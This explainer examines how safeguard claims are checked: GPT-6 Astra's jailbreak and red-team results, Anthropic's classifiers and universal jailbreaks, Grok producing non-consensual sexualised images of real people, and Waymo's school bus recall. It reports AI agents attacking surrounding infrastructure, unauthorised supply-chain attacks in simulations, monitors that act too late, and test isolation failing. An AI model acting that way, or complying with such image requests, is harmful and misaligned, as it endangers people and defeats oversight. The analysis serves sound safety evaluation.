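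In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. It had delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen the protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in that comparison to get past earlier GPT models. The older models were therefore bound to do badly, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which partly guards against overfitting, but the published scores combine both halves. The tests also cover the model alone, without its monitors. The 95% interval for Astra's cyber score is 88.4%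 to 94.4%, which suggests a set of roughly 350 prompts.

In its results with the safeguards on, the card distinguishes old attacks from new ones more clearly than the earlier cards did. When OpenAI replayed previously reported cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, none produced a qualifying result. Systematic variations of established attacks also failed. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them when it published the card. The card does not give the number of new jailbreaks or their success rate.

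Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for Astra. Those criteria require an attack to draw out prohibited behaviour while preserving the model's ability to do the task. This is a better result than for GPT-5.6, when private testers found problems for OpenAI to fix, but the conditions may have differed. The GPT-5.6 testers could see details of the safety monitor's reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions at each stage but not the monitor's reasoning. The card also omits how many hours the testers spent, so nobody can convert their lack of success into a bound.

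The card's section on safeguards reports no test by AISI. AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, has no title announcing a re-test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or Astra. AISI may have tested them without publishing the results.

| Model and tester | What the tester found | What OpenAI did | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI | Universal cyber jailbreak in six hours | Several updates | AISI could not verify the final configuration |
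| GPT-5.5, outside campaigns | Jailbreaks, number not given | Changes to the safeguards | OpenAI reports all verified high-severity ones blocked at launch |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search | Best attack solved 10.0% of tasks | Further mitigations | 0% for the same attack |
| GPT-5.6, four private firms | Findings, number not given | Mitigated all before launch | None by the firms reported |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Worked to mitigate each one | No AISI test of the launch version reported |
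| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated search | New jailbreaks, number not given | Mitigations | Still in progress at release |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private firms | None that met the criteria | Nothing to fix | Not needed |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's biology safeguards and published results for both harmful and harmless requests. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. No outside tester has published both figures for the cyber safeguards.

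The residual risk also depends on who holds the account. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a vulnerability is real. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for verified defenders, it completed 92%. Defenders need this ability to decide which flaws to fix first. An attacker who takes over a verified account gets it too, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it considers. For verified accounts, protection depends largely on identity checks and account security, which jailbreak tests don't measure.

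Astra also has a monitor that looks for harmful actions the user didn't request. OpenAI does not run it on one of its older programming interfaces, and on some requests through the newer one it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. OpenAI warns that, because the monitor runs alongside the agent's work, harm can occur before it intervenes.

OpenAI also calls Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test with decoy targets. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. On 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. The two results come from different scenarios, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a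 developer who relied on the decoy test alone would have expected Astra to do better than earlier models in AISI's simulations too. On 9 September OpenAI had added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A year earlier, Anthropic had seen the same difference between average attacks and the best attack. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

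Before that test, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, partly because the prototype refused many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic put the improved version online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

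The 4.4% figure was accurate for the synthetic prompts, but neither it nor the failure of the earlier participants, who had attacked a stricter version, showed that one method would work on all eight questions. Anthropic published a cheaper successor in January 2026. It reported that in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's, while the system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The following month, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

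### Time to the first universal jailbreak

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Because a pass-or-fail test can't rank systems that all fail eventually, AISI also records how much expert time it takes to find the first universal jailbreak. This measure lets testers adapt as an attacker would, which a catch rate on a fixed set does not. It also relates directly to what developers can hope to achieve. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find one, but AISI's testers often needed only hours.

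AISI reported that finding a biological misuse jailbreak took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours "between model generations". It omits AISI's qualification that this result is for biological misuse. AISI found longer times only for certain models and certain kinds of request.

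*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes the gains to companies' targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, and not to more capable models. The talk's figure of about five hours is for one model on a narrow set of biological requests, and the talk stresses that results vary widely with the type of harm, the company and the testers' access. The six hours for GPT-5.5 concerned cyber requests, so the two figures don't show that the models are equally well protected.

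A single search also gives a very uncertain estimate of the average time to success. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour of work and one search succeeds after T hours, the 95% interval for the average time over many searches runs from T/3.69 to T/0.0253. For the six hours on GPT-5.5, that is about 1.6 to 237 hours. If the 40-fold comparison rests on only one search per model, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,560. The assumption of a constant chance is rough, because real testers learn as they go. A few repeated searches by separate teams would make the measure much more informative.

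The figure depends on the testers' skill as well as luck. An hour from a member of the public in Anthropic's challenge is not equivalent to an hour from a professional who has attacked several generations of the same system. The figure also depends on the testers' access. In the GPT-5.6 rounds, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw the classifiers' labels in real time. In earlier tests of biology safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI models with some guardrails removed and switched off some protections so that it could attack the others separately. Such access makes weaknesses easier to find, so an outsider with the same skill would probably need longer. The GPT-5.5 card does not describe what access AISI had during its six hours.

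Other differences favour the real attacker. A criminal group can work for months, and many groups can search at once. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it without any expert time, so the harm also depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. OpenAI has a round-the-clock programme for responding to new jailbreaks and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating them, but it has not published a typical time from report to fix.

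The measure is most useful when the same team, with the same access, attacks a system before and after a fix. Testers who already know the system should be faster the second time, so a longer time would be good evidence that the fix had made the system stronger. For GPT-5.5, AISI could not compare its six hours with a second time because it was unable to test the final configuration.

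## Grok's image restrictions of January 2026

OpenAI cooperated with AISI when it attacked the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Journalists ran the main published test of Grok's image restrictions, and xAI, the company that makes Grok, did not answer their questions. Grok is a chatbot that also works inside X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, who also owns xAI. Users can tag @Grok in a post and get a public reply with text or an image.

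In late 2025, X users began using this feature to undress people in photos. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, a republished Reuters report, describes a user who pointed Grok to a woman's photo and wrote "Put her into a very transparent mini-bikini". Grok replaced her clothes with a flesh-coloured two-piece. Reuters found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied with such requests.

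Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53%. Of these images, 81% showed people who presented as women, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, as estimated by Google's Gemini model. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

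On 5 January a European Commission spokesman called the output illegal (Fortune, 2026), and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain what it was doing. That week X limited image creation and editing through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X. On 14 January X's safety team announced the main restrictions.

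### What X announced

The central claim, which TechSpot quoted, was that the @Grok account could no longer edit photos of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, also lists the limit to paying subscribers and a geographic block. Gizmodo pointed out that the rules for tagging @Grok in a post differed from those for the Grok tab inside X.

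| Way of using Grok | Restriction | Users | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging @Grok on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | All, including subscribers | All |
| Tagging @Grok on X | Other image creation and editing for subscribers only | Non-subscribers lose access | All |
| Grok on X, including the Grok tab | No images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | All | Only where such images are illegal |
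| Separate Grok app and website | No images of real people in revealing attire, according to Ofcom in October | Not specified | The UK at least |

The worldwide block covered only the @Grok account, so its coverage in the harm formula excluded every request typed into the Grok tab or the separate app. The only protection announced for the tab was the geographic block, and xAI did not name the countries where it applied.

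Outsiders also could not work out from the law which places were on the list. Reuters reported that regulators were still unsure what counts as nudity, how to define consent and whether the user or the platform is responsible. In January it was illegal in Britain to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, but making one became illegal only on 6 February. A company that blocked images "where it's illegal" could have left Britain off the list in January and added it in February without changing its stated policy.

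Some news coverage made X's promise sound broader than it was. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI was stopping people from creating such images with Grok, but X had promised this only for one account and for some countries.

The first checks gave mixed results. The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block on @Grok was not yet working, and TechSpot mentioned reports that users could easily bypass it. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* found that the chatbot was still producing sexualised images in private until Wednesday 14 January, but that this seemed to have stopped by Thursday, at least in some places.

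### The Reuters tests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women based in the US and the UK, then tested Grok more systematically. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They made up stories in which the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed. Reuters reported the test in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February 2026, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the full counts.

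| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 51% to 81% |

One London reporter asked Grok for an image of a colleague in a bikini for an office joke, saying that he was shy and would hate to see it, and Grok made the image. The reporter then said the man had been abused as a child and asked for a more embarrassing pose, and Grok produced two more images.

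In 31 of the 45 cases in which Grok complied in the first round, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Such warnings often failed to stop Grok, but their failure rate cannot be calculated because The Independent does not report how many of the 55 prompts contained each warning. For prompts that mentioned vulnerability, the rate could be anywhere from 56%, if all 55 did, to 100%, if only those 31 did.

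Not every case without a sexualised image counts as a success for a control. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew a different person who seemed to be AI-generated. Some of those outcomes may have come from a filter and others from ordinary faults. A user who got an error could also try again.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The Independent does not report how many prompts each one received. If each received all 98, the upper 95% bound on its rate of producing such images would be about 3%. Whatever the number, the refusals make it hard to argue that the requests were too ambiguous to recognise.

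The fall from 82% to 67% between the two rounds does not show that Grok improved. If its true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to the model or policy, or randomness. The second round is better evidence about the restrictions, because the first began on the day X announced them, when xAI may still have been putting them in place.

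### What 98 prompts can establish

A single image refutes a claim that a system prevents all such images, if the claim covers the place where the tester got the image. The reporters got 29 images two weeks after the announcement, so this was more than an occasional lapse. The restrictions were then either absent from the part of Grok they used or worked only some of the time.

The tests did not refute X's narrower claim about the @Grok account. Reuters observed that the public account no longer produced the same flood of sexualised images. The failures came from the chatbot, and The Independent does not specify whether the reporters used the Grok tab, the app or the website. It also gives no separate counts for the US and the UK, which would have been the most direct test of the geographic block. If Grok had produced nearly all the images in the US and almost none in the UK, the block would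 have been working as described, and the complaint would be about the policy itself.

Across both rounds, 76% of prompts produced an image, but the miss rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The reporters wrote every prompt and stressed the lack of consent more openly than a real user might, which may have given Grok more reason to refuse than a plain request for a bikini picture would. The test could also overstate the miss rate, because Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which xAI may block more reliably. Nine people sending follow-up requests about the same few photos provide less information than 98 independent trials, so the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

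The tests also cannot measure how much the restrictions helped, because the reporters have no matching set of prompts from before 14 January. For public replies, an outsider could repeat the AI Forensics analysis on a later week and compare the number of images and the share in minimal attire. Private images would not appear in such a sample, so to estimate a rate for those, someone would have to review a random sample of requests from xAI's records, along with Grok's responses.

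### Reactions from companies and governments

xAI repeatedly answered Reuters with the sentence "Legacy Media Lies". Neither X nor xAI addressed detailed questions about the images or explained whether anything had changed between the two rounds.

Officials mostly welcomed the restrictions. On 15 January Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The Commission promised to assess the changes carefully, and a spokesperson warned that it would use all its enforcement powers if they proved ineffective.

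After the announcement, authorities in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Neither the Malaysian communications regulator nor the Philippine cybercrime agency replied when Reuters asked for comment, so it is unclear whether they tested the chatbot first. The announcement alone was weak grounds for lifting a block on the whole service, because the worldwide restrictions covered only the @Grok account and a government could not tell from the announcement whether the geographic block applied in its country.

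In the United States, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent Grok from generating non-consensual images of people in bikinis, underwear or suggestive poses. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating non-consensual explicit imagery. The Reuters tests are relevant to the 35 states' question but provide little evidence of whether X and Grok complied with the California order, because the reporters did not request explicit images.

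### Ofcom's audit and the gap in its powers

Ofcom came closest to checking the restrictions itself. Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. In its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as new research begins, Ofcom said its staff would use X, and Grok on X, through Ofcom's own accounts and devices in February and March 2026. Neither the notice nor Ofcom's October update on the case gives any results.

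The audit did not extend to the separate app and website. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it. Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether standalone Grok created illegal images. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI that day, partly to examine whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

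In October Ofcom reported that xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had restricted standalone Grok in January after discussions with the regulator. The restriction was meant to stop people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing attire. Later in the year the company also blocked users with UK internet addresses from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic images on standalone Grok. Ofcom plans to monitor these restrictions but does not report testing them. The London reporter's results from January seem to conflict with that month's restriction, but the reporter may have used Grok on X, or used the app before the restriction took effect.

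Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the investigation as open on 14 October, with no findings. Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of users' reports, and planned another update by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

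Ofcom did find a failure in another of X's controls, the age gate on pornography. Under certain conditions, users who had not proved their age could still see the material, and X changed the system after Ofcom raised the problem. This finding had no direct connection to the Grok images, but it shows that the regulator can find a faulty control when it examines one.

In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X's first quarterly figures met these targets, and Ofcom will compare them with its own tests. Ofcom remains concerned about how well X removes the illegal content, which a target for review time does not measure. X has published no comparable target for Grok's images, such as a maximum share of test requests that may succeed.

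### The European Commission's proceedings

The Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks in the EU, and whether it submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok to the platform. The Commission can impose interim measures if X fails to make meaningful changes.

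The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce the law. A list of fines published the same day in inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* includes only one against X, €120 million over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and platform design. The Commission has not published a test of the January restrictions. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

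Vergnolle mainly criticizes what X declared before the scandal. Large platforms must assess their own risks every year, and none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One of them called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" and the controls as managed. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its assessments because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a system related to it. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave out services they have built into their own. Otherwise, X could keep reporting a low risk for the platform while leaving out the tool that produced the images.

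## Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported that it had fixed cars that drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, could check this claim every school day because its buses carried cameras. By contrast, Ofcom and the European Commission have published no test of Grok's restrictions.

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or showing its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Oncoming drivers must stop too, unless they are on the other side of a divided highway. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless Waymo first stopped for a bus, then drove around its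 front and down its left side while students were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

### The defect and the fix

Waymo explained the defect in the recall document it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking it, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

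Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In October its engineers looked into a rise in the rate of passes and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It reported "successful validation" beforehand but gave no details, such as how many encounters with buses the tests covered or what failure rate would have been too high.

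Waymo's statements about the remaining risk were all in words. The table sets them beside the illegal passes that the Austin district recorded.

| Date | What Waymo declared or did | Passes recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | Finds the cause in October | 14 |
| 5 November | Writes to the district that software updates are in place; starts installing the fix | |
| 5 to 14 November | Installation under way | 5 |
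| 17 November | Finishes installation and tells the district the problem is fixed | |
| 1 December | | 1 |
| 5 December | Announces a recall; claims its cars now do better than human drivers | |
| 10 December | Files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | | 3 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Claims "material improvement" since the update | 2 |

The dated incidents add up to 25, but in January the district gave reporters totals of 23 and 24. The count is therefore uncertain by one or two.

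The five passes in early November do not show whether Waymo's software fix worked, because some cars were still running the old software until 17 November. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers called the passes alarming because they came after Waymo's reassurance. The passes do show that Waymo reassured the district too early. To tell whether the fix worked, an investigator would need to know which software version each car was running, and NHTSA later asked Waymo for that information.

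The pass on 1 December does not have this problem, because every car had the fix by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes a district official who said the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. The district showed Waymo the video on 4 December. The recall report, filed six days later, links 12 citations to the defect, the last from 14 November, and does not mention the 1 December pass. Waymo may have attributed it to another cause.

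### Cameras on 519 buses

Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of these incidents to the district. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's police found them by reviewing camera footage after hearing about the Atlanta case.

The district had installed the cameras in 2024 on all 519 of its buses to catch human drivers. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software picks out footage of possible violations and sends it to BusPatrol, the company that supplies the cameras. BusPatrol's staff discard the cases that don't meet the legal definition. The school district's police decide on the rest and mail any citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo.

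Neither Waymo nor the people checking the footage could change the result by adjusting Waymo's software or definitions. The cameras also ran before, during and after the fix, so the counting method stayed the same.

Waymo's own monitoring found a pass on 22 September that led to no citation. Comparing Waymo's record with the district's suggests that the recall dealt with only part of the problem. The district recorded 19 passes up to 14 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September. The district's videos begin in the first week of school in August, before Waymo had widely deployed the faulty release, so at least some of the passes probably had a different cause that fixing this defect would not remove.

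The cameras cover only one district, while Waymo operates in several cities. They also record only the cars that pass a bus illegally, so they leave out Waymos that wait correctly, much as a log of blocked actions leaves out the actions a classifier allowed.

### The missing number of encounters

The Austin figures up to 12 January show that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses 19 times before the fix and 5 times in the eight weeks after it. Without the number of times the cars met a stopped bus in each period, we can't tell whether the fix worked, did nothing or made matters worse. The numbers of encounters below are invented.

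| | Illegal passes | Encounters with a stopped bus | Share passed illegally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 19 | 3,800 | 0.5% |
| After, if Waymo's traffic near buses grew | 5 | 4,000 | 0.125% |
| After, if school holidays cut encounters in proportion | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| After, if encounters fell further | 5 | 500 | 1% |

The fix removed three quarters of the risk in the first case and had no effect in the second, while the risk doubled in the third.

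The public can measure only passes per week, which is a poor substitute for passes per encounter with a school bus. The district calculated an average of 1.5 passes a week before the fix. At that rate, eight weeks would be expected to produce 12 passes, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about 2%. But the eight weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter break. If buses ran in only five of them, the expected number falls to 7.5 and the chance of five or fewer rises to about 24%. The evidence for an improvement is therefore fairly good if buses ran in all eight weeks, but weak if they ran in only five.

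In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo, among other things, how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA gave Waymo until 20 January to answer and warned that an incomplete reply could cost it up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. Waymo has not published the answer.

The same gap affects Waymo's claim that its cars outperform human drivers around school buses. Austin's police reported more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, against 24 for Waymo. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo received about 1 in 290 of the citations. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 1 in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, a share that neither side has published.

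The district instead compared Waymo with the drivers it cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation. Waymo received two dozen. The comparison is partly unfair because Waymo has many cars on the road and a typical driver has one. It still has some merit, since Waymo's cars run the same software and Waymo can correct all of them at once.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

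The best-documented school bus pass after the recall had a cause that the recall report does not mention. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not regulate vehicles, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo approached a school bus loading students on a street with two lanes in each direction. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

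Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The human drivers did badly too, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often they do.

The November fix stopped the software from moving a car out of a bus's way when it should have waited. In January the software did wait, and the failure came from its uncertainty about the signals and from the person whose job was to resolve that uncertainty. If Waymo tested only for the problem fixed in November, the fix could succeed in testing while cars still passed buses for other reasons.

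A joint test with the district in early December probably could not have revealed this failure. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and spent four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. Such a test can show whether the cars recognise different kinds of flashing lights, but it is less likely to show how a remote assistant responds in traffic or how often a rare error occurs. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

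### The demand to stop at school hours

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had taken the cars off the road during those hours or planned to. The district repeated its demand on 4 December. A district spokesperson told Community Impact that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations".

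Waymo defended itself by citing its overall safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* that Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The company also told regulators that the defect had caused no collisions and that its pedestrian-detection sensors kept working while its cars passed buses.

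Waymo's injury record is relevant to the severity of the risk but is weak evidence about school buses. It covers all of Waymo's driving, and encounters with stopped buses are a tiny part of that. A company could have an excellent overall record and still pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Collisions with children near buses are rare enough that a few dozen passes without one don't show that the passes were safe. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos.

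The two sides also applied different standards. The district wanted a guarantee of no violations, while Waymo claimed to be better than human drivers. Five passes in eight weeks do not meet the district's standard but are compatible with Waymo's claim.

The main argument for the district's demand is that suspending service would have reduced exposure to nearly zero during those hours whether or not the software worked. It would also have shut down Waymo's service in the city for more than eight hours each school day. Avoiding streets with bus stops at those times might have achieved much of the benefit with less disruption.

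Waymo did restrict its service in two recalls in 2026, according to NHTSA's recall notices. It tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving when cars were at risk of entering closed freeway construction zones. In both cases Waymo had no permanent fix yet. In Austin, it kept driving because it believed it already had one, though evidence from the district's cameras was casting doubt on that belief.

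### How a recall query works

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects reports and asks the manufacturer questions. If the concern remains, it can move to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often comes before a recall. A manufacturer can also recall its vehicles without waiting for NHTSA to finish, as Waymo did during the preliminary evaluation. The manufacturer must then report the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy.

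A software recall doesn't necessarily involve returning vehicles to a workshop. Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had updated them three weeks before it filed, so no further repairs were needed. The filing put the defect and the remedy on the public record, which gave NHTSA a specific claim to check.

NHTSA opens a recall query to check a remedy when it has reason to think the remedy may not have corrected the defect. The manufacturer must answer questions about the remedy and later incidents, and NHTSA can press for a new or wider recall if it finds the remedy inadequate. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

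NHTSA had used the procedure for driving software before. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to add warnings and checks meant to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was steering. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into the remedy because updated cars had crashed and its own preliminary tests of them had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The query was still open in 2025, more than a year later.

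In the harm formula's terms, Tesla's remedy had a possible gap in coverage because drivers could switch part of it off. Waymo controls the software on every car, so its remedy had complete coverage from 17 November. Any later Waymo failures must come from the remedy not working well enough or from causes it was not designed to address.

NHTSA also closes investigations without a recall. In April 2026 it ended one into a Tesla feature that moves a car remotely around parking areas. Tesla had issued several software updates, and the incidents were infrequent and minor. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, NHTSA stressed that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

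### Two open federal investigations

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation of Waymo and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it.

NHTSA gave as a reason for opening the query that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the evaluation came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the opening document. The document marks the total as confidential. In Austin's record up to mid-January, only 6 of the 25 dated passes came after that November date, so NHTSA must know of many later incidents or of incidents elsewhere. If its count includes Austin's first 19, at least 20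 came after the fix.

If Waymo had promised to end the behaviour, a majority of incidents occurring after the fix would be a serious failure of the remedy, but it does not show that the rate stayed the same. If NHTSA kept counting until November 2026, the period after the fix contained two to three times as many school weeks as the period before it, and Waymo was expanding to new cities. If NHTSA stopped counting in early 2026, a majority after the fix would be much worse for Waymo. The encounter figures that NHTSA requested could settle whether the rate changed.

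Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is accurate, and if districts' cameras are still recording as before, it is better evidence than anything from the first two months. April to early November contained about 20 weeks of school, and even at one citation every two weeks, the chance of receiving none would be less than 1 in 20,000. But no outsider has confirmed the claim, and it excludes passes in places where nobody issues citations. It also dates the improvement to about four months after Waymo declared the remedy complete, so Waymo could be right about its cars today even if NHTSA finds that the November 2025 fix was inadequate.

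The NTSB's investigation of the January pass and the similar incidents in Austin was also still open in November 2026, according to a Reuters story that Bot Mutiny cites. The NTSB intends to determine the probable cause of these incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. No school bus was involved, so that case doesn't show whether the recall remedy worked.

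## Test isolation at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic found failures in its own safety tests by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI had disclosed a breach. Austin's police found Waymo's violations in a similar way, by reviewing old camera footage after hearing about a case in Atlanta. Isolation, the control meant to keep an AI agent under test from reaching outside systems, failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

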